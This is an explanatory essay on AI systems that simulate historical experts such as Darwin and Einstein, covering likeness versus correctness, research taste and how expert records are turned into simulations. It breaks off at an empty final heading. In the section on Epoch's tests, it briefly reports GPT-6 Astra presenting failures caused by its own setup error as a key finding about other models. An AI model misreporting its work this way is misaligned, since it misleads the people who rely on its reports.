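# AI simulations of historical experts in research and decision-making, and the risks of trusting them

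## What a simulated expert is and what it means for one to be accurate

A simulated expert is an AI system that answers questions as a named expert, or a certain kind of expert, would. Its builders work from the expert's record, meaning everything the person left that a system can learn from, such as papers, letters, notebooks, lectures and recorded decisions. Dead scientists are popular subjects. Fortune (2023) reported that a chatbot version of Albert Einstein on Character.AI, a website where people make their own AI characters, had answered 1.6 million messages by July 2023, on topics from relativity to choosing a pet.

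A gardener might ask a simulated Charles Darwin about an experiment with snapdragons. The gardener crossed ordinary plants with a peloric variety, whose flowers are radially symmetrical, and all the offspring had ordinary flowers. When those plants were left to fertilise themselves, their seed produced 88 plants with ordinary flowers and 37 with peloric ones. The gardener wants to know what explains this and what the next sowing will produce.

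The gardener is invented, but the numbers come from Darwin's 1868 book *The Variation of Animals and Plants under Domestication*, which also lists two plants that fell in between. His answer is on record there too. He supposed that two tendencies were competing inside the plants. The tendency towards ordinary flowers prevailed in the first generation, and the tendency towards peloric flowers seemed to gain strength by skipping a generation.

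Gregor Mendel had published the right answer two years earlier, from his work on peas. Each plant carries two copies of a hereditary factor, one from each parent. The first-generation hybrids carry one copy of each kind, and the ordinary copy masks the peloric one. When the hybrids fertilise themselves, one offspring in four receives two peloric copies, which gives three ordinary plants to every peloric one. Among 125 plants, that means about 94 ordinary and 31 peloric. Chance alone produces a departure as large as Darwin's almost a quarter of the time, so his counts of 88 and 37 are consistent with the rule. Mendel's account also predicts, more definitely than Darwin's, what will happen if the plants go on fertilising themselves. The peloric plants will breed true, as will about a third of the ordinary ones, and the rest will split three to one again.

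### How a language model comes to write as Darwin

Nearly every simulated expert today runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. Given the opening of a document, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The *persona selection model*, a short account by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, compares such a model to a very sophisticated autocomplete.

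Language models are first trained to predict text. To do this well, a model has to learn how different kinds of writers would continue, whether the text is a Victorian naturalist's letter, a forum argument or a sermon. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this stage as one in which models learn to simulate a wide range of characters. Later training draws out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that most users meet. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) compares the model to a performer in improvised theatre who starts without a fixed part. Many characters are compatible with the conversation so far, and each further word rules some of them out.

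Simulating Darwin then means narrowing the range to him. The simplest way is persona prompting, which means instructing a general model to answer as a certain person. This changes the text the model has to continue but not the model itself. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) simulated Darwin this way. Their prompt names him, places him in Victorian England around 1882, describes his manner (careful, modest, inclined to hedge) and lists the subjects he knew. It also rules out Mendelian genetics, DNA and all science after 1882.

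Retrieval adds evidence by looking up relevant passages of the record and giving them to the model when it answers. Ask Jewish Lives, a free website, bases its answers on a series of published biographies. In the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Want to ask Einstein about Zionism?* (2026), a journalist describes asking the site's Einstein about a Jewish state. It replied in the first person that, for him, being a nation had never required having a nation-state, and footnotes led to Steven Gimbel's biography of Einstein. Replies on the site often paraphrase the biographies, so a first-person answer can reflect the biographer's portrayal of Einstein more closely than Einstein himself.

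Fine-tuning alters the model itself by training it further on a smaller body of text. That text may be the expert's own, as when Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, used the works of Daniel Dennett. It may also be synthetic. *A Platform for Interactive AI Character Experiences* (Wampfler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes Digital Einstein, a talking figure at ETH Zurich. The team had the language model GPT-4o write imaginary conversations with Einstein on 62 topics, then fine-tuned a smaller model on them, so the smaller model learned GPT-4o's portrayal of Einstein.

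Every language model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training included no text. For a general model in use today, that date falls more than a century after Darwin's death. The model has therefore learned Mendel's laws, and instructing it to ignore them does not remove them. Some researchers instead build period-limited models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date. Even then, the date is only a rough guide to what one person knew. Mendel's paper appeared sixteen years before Darwin died, but *Mendel and Darwin* (Fairbanks, 2019) concludes that all the available evidence indicates Darwin knew nothing of Mendel.

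### Four meanings of "accurate"

Someone who calls the simulated Darwin accurate may only mean that it has his style, which is easy to produce and is what a reader notices first. For example, when asked which smell takes him back somewhere, Sturgeon and colleagues' simulated Darwin recalls the damp odour of tropical vegetation and the forests of Brazil, which Darwin first saw on the voyage of the *Beagle*. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote that answer as training material.

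A stricter reader may want the reply to agree with the positions Darwin put on record. For the snapdragons, a reply about a latent tendency regaining its strength would pass. A system with retrieval could produce that reply just by finding the page of his book where the explanation is printed, and anyone with the book could check it.

Accuracy is harder to assess when it means making the same judgement the expert would have made on a new case. Suppose the gardener gives the simulated Darwin a copy of Mendel's paper. Darwin never commented on it, so historians have to estimate what he would have said. Opitz, Pavone and Corsello (2016), in *The power of stories in Pediatrics and Genetics*, repeat a suggestion by the geneticist C. D. Darlington about how Darwin would have reacted. In 1864 the botanist Joseph Hooker told Darwin about the plant hybrids of Charles Naudin, whose results anticipated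 the essence of Mendel's. Darwin replied, "I cannot think it will hold," and attributed the return of parental characters to a wider law by which crossing brings back the traits of remote ancestors. On that evidence he would probably have resisted Mendel as well. One letter can't establish this for certain, because Mendel's careful counts might have persuaded him where Naudin's results did not. Still, a simulated Darwin that responds to the paper with delight is most likely inaccurate, even if it writes perfect Victorian prose and reproduces all of Darwin's published opinions.

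Ask Jewish Lives provides a similar, if minor, example. The journalist asked the site's Sigmund Freud to interpret a dream about holding up a busload of people because he could not pack his suitcase. He got no answer until he reworded the question, and then the simulated Freud explained how he would go about interpreting the dream if the journalist were his patient. A biography could supply Freud's method but not its application to this particular dream.

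Finally, "accurate" can mean that the system follows the same steps of reasoning as the expert. Howard (2009), in *Why didn't Darwin discover Mendel's laws?*, reconstructs the reasoning that led Darwin to miss the significance of his own counts of 88 and 37. Darwin held that evolution works through minute differences accumulating over immense periods, a way of thinking he took from the geologist Charles Lyell. He classed striking either-or differences, such as a peloric flower, as "sports", useful to fanciers but unimportant in nature. But the laws of inheritance are plainly visible only in either-or differences, because many hereditary factors and the environment blur them in continuous traits such as weight or vigour. Howard concludes that Darwin missed the laws less from any lack of talent or numeracy than because of ideas he already had, which had served him very well elsewhere.

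A system that reasoned like this could apply Darwin's commitments to Mendel's work as well as Naudin's, and then to the next question about breeding. Another system might simply find the letter to Hooker and reword it. Both would reject Mendel's ideas, so nobody could distinguish the systems from that reply alone. They would differ later, on a question that no letter answers.

A simulated expert can sound like a historical figure without holding to that figure's beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues tested simulations of fifteen figures from the past. Under a persona prompt, the model Llama 3.3 70B answered questions about its name, birthplace and occupation in character every time. Fine-tuning on 300 in-character replies per figure raised its score for how deeply in character it answered open questions from 59 to 87 out of 100. The researchers then started the fine-tuned model off with a claim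 that the figure would have believed but that is now known to be false, and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model stood by the claim 14% of the time. When asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim, it reasoned from the claim 35% of the time. Under the same challenge, it stood by claims that the figure believed and that are still true 65% of the time. Often the model kept the voice of a figure such as Darwin while replacing the false claim with a modern view.

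More thorough training can reduce this weakness. Open Character Training starts with a written description of the figure's voice and worldview, trains the model to prefer answers that fit that description, and then trains it on self-descriptions written in character. After this training, the same model defended the false beliefs 62% of the time and reasoned from them 70% of the time.

These figures are better evidence of whether a model maintains a consistent worldview than of whether that worldview is Darwin's. A language model wrote the claims, half of which were general beliefs of the time, and a language model also judged the replies. There is also no score for the real Darwin, who was famously cautious and might have wavered if told that many experts disagreed.

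### Likeness and correctness

All four meanings compare the simulation with the person. Likeness is how close the simulation's answers are to those the expert gave or would have given. Correctness is how close an answer is to the truth, whoever gave it. In the snapdragon example, a reply about competing tendencies has excellent likeness to Darwin but is wrong. The correct reply is about three-to-one ratios, which Darwin would not have written about. Improving the likeness would not help the gardener, because the simulation would only give the wrong answer more reliably.

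On other questions, the answer that is faithful to the expert is also correct. Darwin set out to show that cross-fertilised plants thrive better than self-fertilised ones, and Howard judges that he established it beyond all doubt. A faithful copy of Darwin would serve a gardener well on that question. But a gardener who could tell which questions Darwin got right would have little need to ask the copy.

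In their materials, Sturgeon and colleagues separated falsehoods that the historical figure would have believed from those the figure would have recognised as false. A simulated Darwin that repeats one of Darwin's own mistakes is faithful to him, but its answer is wrong. If it asserts something Darwin knew to be untrue, it fails as a copy too. A reply can also be correct but unlike Darwin because it draws on modern knowledge. That reply would help a gardener who wanted a correct answer but mislead a historian who wanted to know how Darwin thought. Either of them might credit Darwin with an insight that came from the model's other training data.

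Most people who consult an expert want correct advice. They want the seeds to come up as predicted or the investment to pay off, and they choose the expert because the expert was so often right. But a builder works from a record of what the expert said, which makes resemblance to the expert an easier aim than correctness. A builder can compare a reply with the expert's letters in an afternoon, whereas finding out whether advice on an open question was good may take years. Often correctness is not the aim anyway. Wampfler and colleagues name believability, flexibility and realism as the goals for their platform, which are sensible for an exhibit that people chat with.

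People also consult simulated experts when the stakes are higher, as when they hold long conversations with simulations of the investor Warren Buffett in search of financial advice. Jason Wild, a business consultant who spoke to Quartz, thought that such a system could supply Buffett's philosophy but not the judgement that comes from living through events. Shahrzad Rafati, who runs an AI content company, similarly said that a simulated Buffett can repeat what he said about value investing in 1985 or 2008, but cannot give his view of a market shift that happened this morning. Neither had run a test, but both drew the same distinction as the snapdragon example, between an expert's stated positions and the expert's judgement on a new case.

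How well an expert is documented doesn't show whether the expert was right, either. Darwin is close to an ideal subject for simulation because so many of his published and private writings survive, but he was wrong about the snapdragons. Mendel, who was right about them, would be much harder to simulate because most of his papers are lost. His successor as abbot burned those that remained at Mendel's death.

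### A person, a type or a brain

Some systems simulate a type of expert instead of a named person. Five of the fifteen figures in the experiment by Sturgeon and colleagues were types, including a 1930s radio engineer and a Renaissance adviser. Accuracy is a looser standard for a type, because there is no single engineer whose answers the system should match, and real engineers of the 1930s disagreed with one another. A simulation of a named person, however, has to reproduce that person's peculiarities, which are presumably why someone would want Darwin instead of another Victorian naturalist.

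A system named after a famous person may partly simulate a general type of person. Sturgeon and colleagues tested for this with a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and scores how true a statement registers there. Such probes may partly track how plausible a statement sounds. The researchers gave Llama 32 biographical facts about a figure and measured how much better the figure's own false beliefs scored on the probe than other falsehoods. The advantage was 0.88 on the probe's scale. It was still 0.67 with facts about the other historical figures, and about a third with general encyclopaedia-style facts. So in Llama, a good part of simulating a figure such as Darwin was simulating somebody from the past. In a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, only the matching facts had the effect, so the proportion varies between models.

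A simulated expert learns from what the expert put into words. Anything Darwin learned by watching and handling his pigeons and seedlings over decades, but never wrote down, can enter the system only as a guess. Simulating an expert is different from copying a whole brain, which would mean reproducing a person's nervous system in a computer in enough detail for the copy to think as the original did. Nobody has done this for a human being, and no quantity of letters would make it possible.

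## What simulated experts are supposed to speed up

Copying whole brains is still the ideal behind one proposal for simulated experts from AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. In the ideal version, alignment researchers consent to having their minds copied into computers. Thousands of copies, working far faster than humans, might then solve the alignment problem within years or even months. The proposal would start with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small group known for its warnings about AI.

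Since nobody can copy a mind, the proposal is to approximate one by fine-tuning the best available language model on everything a researcher has written, and to repeat this whenever a better model comes out. People could ask the resulting model to find ways around a plan for confining a dangerous AI, criticise a research roadmap, or explain how a surprisingly simple solution could go wrong.

This assumes that a researcher's writings contain most of what makes the researcher useful. The suggested first step is even more modest, a prompt that tells a general model to be the world's top alignment expert and lists opinions for it to hold, such as that self-improving AI will very likely arrive before 2030. Such a prompt simulates a type of expert and settles in advance some questions that a user might want the expert to judge. One reader of the proposal suggested putting the same questions to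 the replica and the researcher, then having the researcher rate the replica as a substitute. This would measure how closely the replica resembles the researcher, but measuring whether its answers are correct would be much harder because nobody yet knows how to solve the alignment problem.

Another proposal is to have simulations of dead experts mentor young researchers. On Think Tanks, a website about policy research organisations, published a fictional case study of this, which its author produced with ChatGPT. Maria, a doctoral student in economics, meets an avatar of the late Richard Kepler, an expert on monetary policy in crises. She shows it her survey of central bank presidents, and it suggests correlations and theories based on Kepler's work and the latest research. It also helps her choose her research questions and debates with her as Kepler debated with his peers. She rehearses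 her thesis defence with it, and her work wins accolades.

The avatar is supposed to combine Kepler's views with research he never read and still advise as he would have. The case study gives reason to doubt this, because it ends with Maria feeling connected to a lineage of astrophysicists, although she and her mentor are economists. ChatGPT most likely drifted towards the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who appears far more often in its training text than the economist. A simulation of another little-known scholar could drift towards a famous one in the same way.

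The boldest proposal would have copies of one expert work against each other. Stories of mathematical breakthroughs often feature someone who spends years trying to prove a statement, tries on a whim to disprove it, and succeeds within hours. A computer search could try both from the start. For an unsolved problem, one could run two thousand simulations of John von Neumann, a twentieth-century mathematician famous for his speed and range, with half certain that the statement is true and half certain that it is false. After the equivalent of centuries of work, each group would look for flaws in the other's results, and whatever survived would be the starting point for the next round.

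The example offered is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. It is an awkward choice because Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed decades ago that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove the hypothesis, so both camps would have to argue for new axioms.

The plan also depends on instilling a belief that lasts. Sturgeon and colleagues' fine-tuned model usually abandoned a historical figure's false beliefs when challenged, although more thorough training made it retain most of them. Belief in an open conjecture may be easier to instil, since the model has no settled answer to revert to.

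### Which gains depend on the expert

A simulated expert is available when the real one is dead, busy or too expensive, which is much of the appeal of the Kepler avatar. Builders can also run thousands of copies, and each may work faster than a person. But any language model offers these advantages. A student can ask an ordinary chatbot a question at midnight, and a laboratory can run a thousand sessions of the same general model.

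Some laboratories already work this way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's researchers use coding agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks. In October 2026 the median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day at list prices. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October. These are general-purpose agents, and researchers got the benefit of running many at once without modeling them on an admired scientist.

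Using more AI agents doesn't guarantee more varied research, though. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a study in which 936 AI agents published 936 papers in 12 weeks. People chose the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. In a blind comparison with recent human preprints, the agents' papers scored higher on rigour and clarity but lower on novelty and significance. Of the human papers, 89% introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. Without human direction, the agents concentrated on small models and slight variations on existing benchmarks.

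Those agents weren't simulated experts. Giving them the outlooks of many different scientists might have spread them out, which would be a gain from simulation. A thousand copies of one scientist would probably cluster even more, because they would share that scientist's habits as well as the underlying model. The von Neumann proposal gives its two camps opposite beliefs, but both would still approach the problem as von Neumann would.

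The choice of expert matters most for research taste, the ability to tell which untested ideas are worth pursuing. Maria could get facts and encouragement from any chatbot, but she consults a simulation of Kepler because he was good at picking questions.

### What research taste is worth

A simple calculation shows why taste differs from the other gains. Suppose a laboratory is looking for a new battery material. Checking one idea costs *c*, and a share *p* of the ideas succeed. The laboratory checks an average of 1/*p* ideas for each success, so each success costs *c*/*p* on average. If a check costs $10,000 and 2% of ideas succeed, the laboratory checks an average of 50 ideas per success and pays $500,000.

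If an adviser with better taste doubles *p* to 4%, the laboratory checks 25 ideas per success, and the cost per success falls by half, to $250,000. Ten copies of an adviser with ordinary taste propose ten times as many ideas, so the laboratory spends ten times as much on checking them and gets ten times as many successes, still at $500,000 each.

The copies can still save time. If each check takes a month and the laboratory runs one at a time, the first success takes 50 months on average. If it runs ten at once, the first success takes about five and a half months. But the laboratory needs ten sets of equipment for this, which simulated advisers can't supply.

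Cheaper ideas reduce the cost of a success only slightly. If a human scientist's time adds $500 to the cost of each idea, each success costs $525,000. A simulation that supplied equally good ideas for free would lower that to $500,000, a saving of less than 5%. Repetition can make simulations more expensive than the human scientist. If half of their proposals duplicate others and the laboratory checks them all anyway, each distinct success costs $1 million.

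An adviser that screens other people's ideas can also reject good ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 ideas would work, which is the original rate, and the adviser keeps 100 ideas, including 10 of those 20. The success rate rises to 10% and each success costs $100,000, but the laboratory never finds the other 10. Some of those may be ideas that a faithful copy rejects because the expert tended to underrate them, as Darwin underrated the either-or differences in his snapdragons.

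Halving *c* reduces *c*/*p* as much as doubling *p* does, so making checks faster or cheaper is as good as improving taste. So taste matters most where checks are slow or expensive, as in clinical trials, and least where a computer can check almost immediately whether an attempt worked.

### The Riemann hypothesis and general models

Simulated experts may matter little if general models can make great discoveries without imitating anyone. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof was written as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every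 step of an argument. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed it.

Claude is a general-purpose model, not a copy of Bernhard Riemann or any other mathematician. If such a model can help answer a question that generations of experts could not, there seems to be little reason to make it resemble one of them. Imitation might even make it less capable, because a faithful copy would also reproduce the expert's limits.

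A living expert did take part in the proof, however. Alpöge had been preparing for the problem since his student days by learning every tool he thought might bear on it. By his account, quoted at length in Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026), he set the direction by deciding to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified setting. He then guided the work to a situation analogous to that setting, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* describes the result as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines make discoveries neither could have made alone.

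So the proof is clearer evidence that a simulated expert wasn't needed than that expert taste wasn't needed. It is hard to tell how much Alpöge's direction contributed, because nobody has reported what Claude would have done without him. Expert taste may also have been enough without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival 900-page draft proof with no AI assistance, and mathematicians are still working through it.

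A system with poor taste can also do unusually well in mathematics, because once a proof is written in Lean, checking it takes no laboratory, patients or panel of judges. In terms of the battery example, *c* is small, so a searcher can tolerate many failures. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, in which case models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle with tasks such as planning a wedding.

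### Judgement on open-ended work

The best argument that expert judgement is still needed comes from tests of AI on ordinary professional work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tried to automate its own jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 realistic tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got roughly the context a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

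*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch sets for its employees. Even so, none of the work would have been accepted from a person without revision. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work requiring judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small an allowance of text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities.

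In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the newer versions of both leaders. None met the employee standard, including the two that top Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. However, Epoch had already dropped one task from the October round because AI did it well enough. Hong and colleagues explain that Fable 5.1 can produce an acceptable basic chart in one try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Anyone planning to spend a year building a simulated expert has to consider that general models may take over more such tasks in the meantime.

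Another Epoch test comes closer to measuring research taste. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model learns from its own previous mistakes. The best AI attempts achieved 15% of that technique's performance gains, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. These early results are based on a single human technique, so the percentage might be very different for another.

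Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended tasks. They point out that most attempts to measure whether AI can automate AI research use verifiable tasks, where progress has been rapid. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

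They also argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. A thousand copies of a great pharmacologist would mostly lengthen the queue for trials, whereas one adviser who could pick the right candidates would shorten it. Kapoor and colleagues would start from the bottleneck and ask whether trials could become faster and more efficient, which would help no matter who had chosen the drugs.

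A simulated expert normally runs on a general model, so it would make up for that model's weakness only if the expert's record contained the missing judgement and the system could apply it to new problems. None of these tests included a simulated expert. A direct comparison would run the same model twice on the same budget, once with an expert's record and once without, and count how many of its chosen ideas succeeded each time. Training a general model to rank research ideas might provide the same judgement without simulating anyone.

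People who work with the strongest agents still see a difference between the agents' research taste and that of human researchers. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that the agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

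iXBT reports that OpenAI's staff gave people most of the credit for the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers in safety and in the later stages of training attributed all the main ideas to people. Researchers on the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, said they had developed some ideas with the company's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Another researcher in that group thought their own judgment of which ideas deserved attention was still better than the agent's, but was not at all confident that this would last.

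## How an expert's record is turned into a simulation

People want a simulated expert mainly for judgement about which ideas deserve attention, the part of an expert's work that the record covers worst. Papers, books and lectures describe the ideas that worked, or at least those their author thought worth writing up. Ideas the expert dropped after ten minutes' thought usually go unrecorded, as do the reasons for dropping them.

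### What the record leaves out

In 1963 the biologist Peter Medawar asked whether the scientific paper was a fraud, and answered that it was, because its form misrepresents the thinking behind it. Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history*, an essay from a venture capital firm's publication, argues that little has changed. A paper goes straight from hypothesis to result to conclusion, and leaves out the theories its authors abandoned, the methods they could not afford and the inconclusive data. Mathematicians write the same way. *Learning the Mathematical Process* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, says its author has sometimes spent weeks proving a theorem and written up only the last day's work.

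Another biologist, François Jacob, called what goes missing "night science". The Scholarly Kitchen's *Cultivating Serendipity and Protecting Night Science* (2026) describes it as the haphazard and sometimes illogical connections that researchers pursue on the way to a discovery.

Letters and notebooks fill some of the gaps. In a letter to Hooker about Naudin's hybrids, Darwin rejects an idea and explains why. Experts are also more likely to admit doubts to a friend than in print. But such letters are available only if the expert chose to explain his reasoning and the letters survived. Few experts write down their reasoning before they know the outcome, though physicians sometimes do. In the published case conferences used to build Dr. CaBot, a simulated diagnostician, a doctor works through a patient's symptoms before hearing the diagnosis.

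Practical skill is even harder to find on paper. *Teaching AI How Science Actually Works*, Reinhardt's proposal for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gives the example of making carbon nanotubes. The published method might be to heat a carbon feedstock to 800°C in a reactor with a nickel catalyst. Anyone who tries it also has to know that the reactor takes three hours to reach a steady temperature, that contamination from the last run affects the yield, that the nickel particles must be a certain size, and that the feedstock varies from batch to batch. Experts use this kind of know-how without having put it into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi named it tacit knowledge in the 1960s.

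Experts can also be wrong about what they do. Carl Zimmer's report in The New York Times (2026) describes Charlie Low, a laboratory technician famous for her "magic hands", the term scientists use for people whose experiments always seem to work. Footage of her extracting RNA from cells showed that at one step she unknowingly let the chemicals react for 120 seconds instead of the official 90, because she started her timer after the reaction had begun. The extra time improved the experiment. If her notes gave 90 seconds, a simulation built from them would recommend the shorter, less effective time.

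### Getting rules out of experts

Builders first ran into this problem with expert systems, programs that reasoned from if-then rules supplied by a specialist. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes PUFF, an expert system that diagnosed lung disease for a medical centre in San Francisco. PUFF used 55 rules to interpret measurements taken while a patient breathed through a tube connected to an instrument. One rule assigned a certainty of 0.9 to a diagnosis of emphysema if the airways were obstructed, the lungs were unusually large and two other measurements were abnormal.

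Engineers worked out these rules, which no medical textbook contained, with one expert from 100 selected cases. They added rules, ran more cases and went back to the expert when PUFF got something wrong. The gaps in the rules sometimes surprised or frustrated the expert. The work took less than 50 hours of the expert's time. On 150 further cases, PUFF agreed with the expert between about 90% and 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how closely their severity ratings had to match. These figures don't show how often PUFF's diagnoses were correct.

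Feigenbaum thought much of an expert's knowledge stays private because the expert cannot share it: "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." But he thought a second person could uncover it by patiently working through many specific problems.

*Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter on the infectious-disease system MYCIN, describes how an expert and an engineer refined the system's rules. The expert told the engineer which rules to add or change. The engineer made the changes and reran old cases to see whether anything had broken. If something had, the two discussed it and started over. Otherwise, the expert tried new cases until a problem appeared. MYCIN's builders came to see the time this took as one of the key problems in building an expert system. Even a single rule could be difficult to write, because the expert had to say how certain its conclusion was, and some experts found that hard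 without seeing similar rules.

The routine also needs a living expert. Nobody can show Darwin a wrong conclusion and ask which step he objects to, so a simulation of him lacks the correction that PUFF and MYCIN depended on.

Engineers of that period used several kinds of interview, which *BC Protocol* (2026) reviews. An expert might answer a fixed series of questions, think aloud while carrying out a task, or reconstruct the reasoning behind a past decision made under pressure. Language models can learn from reasoning in ordinary prose, so engineers no longer have to convert the answers into if-then rules, but the interviews are still used. *Expert Mind* (2026) combines interviews with think-aloud sessions to preserve what specialists in the energy industry know, and stores the results for a language model to look up.

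An experiment with mathematics tutors suggests that studying what experts do works better than asking them to explain it. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) draws on an existing set of conversations in which a young pupil makes a mistake. Expert teachers had written down how they would reply. Four expert tutors had also explained their approach in interviews, which earlier researchers had condensed into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations, with both novice and expert replies, to the language model GPT-4o and asked it to infer the experts' thinking.

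GPT-4o then replied to new mistakes using one guide or the other, and a language model scored the replies out of ten. Replies based on the inferred guide scored about a quarter of a point higher than those based on the interview guide. When inexperienced people wrote replies after reading one of the guides, the gap was about half a point. A guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations did no better than the interview guide, so the inferred guide's advantage came from the experts' actual behaviour.

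The inferred guide's advantage over the interview guide was clearest in tone. The interview guide listed encouragement as only one option among many, whereas under the inferred guide tutors were to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and finish with praise. The two guides did not differ reliably in usefulness. GPT-4o's replies with the inferred guide also scored higher than the experts' own. That may be good for pupils, but it means the guide was better at producing high-scoring replies than at reproducing the experts. The method also needs a record of behaviour, and for most dead scientists little survives except their own accounts of what they did.

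### Recording experts while they work

Several groups now want to record much more. Transfyr, the start-up that filmed Low, puts cameras on scientists' heads and above their benches, and has them quietly describe their work aloud instead of keeping notebooks. It then trains AI models to recognise every object and action. It also tracks the lot numbers on boxes of gloves, in case their fumes affect an experiment. Reinhardt proposes to spend $2 billion over eight years on new laboratories that would do serious research while recording everything from body-camera video to keystrokes. Twenty laboratories would start as pilots, and five would continue after two years.

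It isn't clear yet that such recordings improve science. Brian Nosek, an expert on replication, told The New York Times that Transfyr could find out by taking 50 laboratories, tracking half of their experiments and comparing the progress. Harry Collins, a sociologist who has studied tacit knowledge for more than 50 years, was optimistic about molecular biology, where many of the fundamental questions have answers, but sceptical about fields in which scientists disagree even about which experiments will reveal something important. Mathematics may be harder still. Computational Complexity argues that even a camera on every mathematician probably wouldn't be enough, because most breakthroughs happen inside people's heads and they can rarely explain them.

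Recording decisions might do more for taste than recording hands. Alasdair Russell, who leads a genome-editing group at Cambridge, has begun logging his group's discussions as a branching graph. An idea splits in two when a meeting produces two plausible experiments, and it goes dark when somebody quietly stops pursuing it. Air Street Press wants each decision in such a log to include:

- the evidence available at that moment
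- the candidates considered, even those that someone dismissed in a sentence
- the expected result, confidence and cost for each candidate
- the choice and the reason for it
- what happened next
- how the scientist's view changed

The scientist would have to commit to the choice and the reasons before seeing the outcome, because hindsight makes a lucky guess look inevitable.

Even a perfect log lacks the results of experiments the laboratory didn't run. If a laboratory considers five battery materials and tests one, it learns nothing about the other four. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A model trained on the log can learn to imitate the laboratory's choices, but the log isn't enough to tell whether they were good. If the laboratory never used cryo-electron microscopy because it didn't own the microscope, the model could also wrongly learn that the technique is rarely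 worth using. To address this, the essay proposes that funders pay laboratories to run the second-best experiment now and then.

Anthropic's researchers work in a tool that logs their reasoning, detours and results by default, so the company could test models on decisions from real coding sessions. It took 129 points where a person's decision could have been better, showed models the work so far and asked them what to do next. Claude Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64% of the time. At 127 other points, where the person had already chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. No such log exists for Darwin, and none can be made now.

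### Putting the record in the prompt

The quickest way to use a record is to paste part of it into a persona prompt. *DeepConnect* (2026), a system for finding research partners in other fields, lets users rehearse a first conversation with a simulation of a potential partner. It gives the language model GPT-5.1 the researcher's name, fields and the abstracts of all their publications. The prompt instructs the model to rely only on those publications, reflect the researcher's perspective and state when a topic is outside their documented expertise. The system uses the same model for every researcher and changes only the context it supplies.

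The instruction to admit ignorance helps keep the model from making things up, but it also prevents the simulation from answering the questions for which people most want an expert. A simulated Darwin that followed it would have to decline to answer the gardener's question about Mendel's paper. Without the instruction, the model would answer from its general knowledge and its impression of Darwin. Either way, abstracts are a weak basis for simulating an expert's perspective, because they are the most polished part of an already polished document.

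Adding more text to the prompt helps only up to a point. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model rewrote short texts, such as tweets, in the voice of particular authors. The prompt contained up to 20 excerpts from each author's writing, but the results peaked at five. Further excerpts may reveal little more about an author's style, and the model may not be able to use a long prompt effectively. Five excerpts can convey an expert's voice but not their views on every subject. A builder with a larger record can train the model on all of it, or store it and look up the relevant part for each question.

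### Training on the expert's own words

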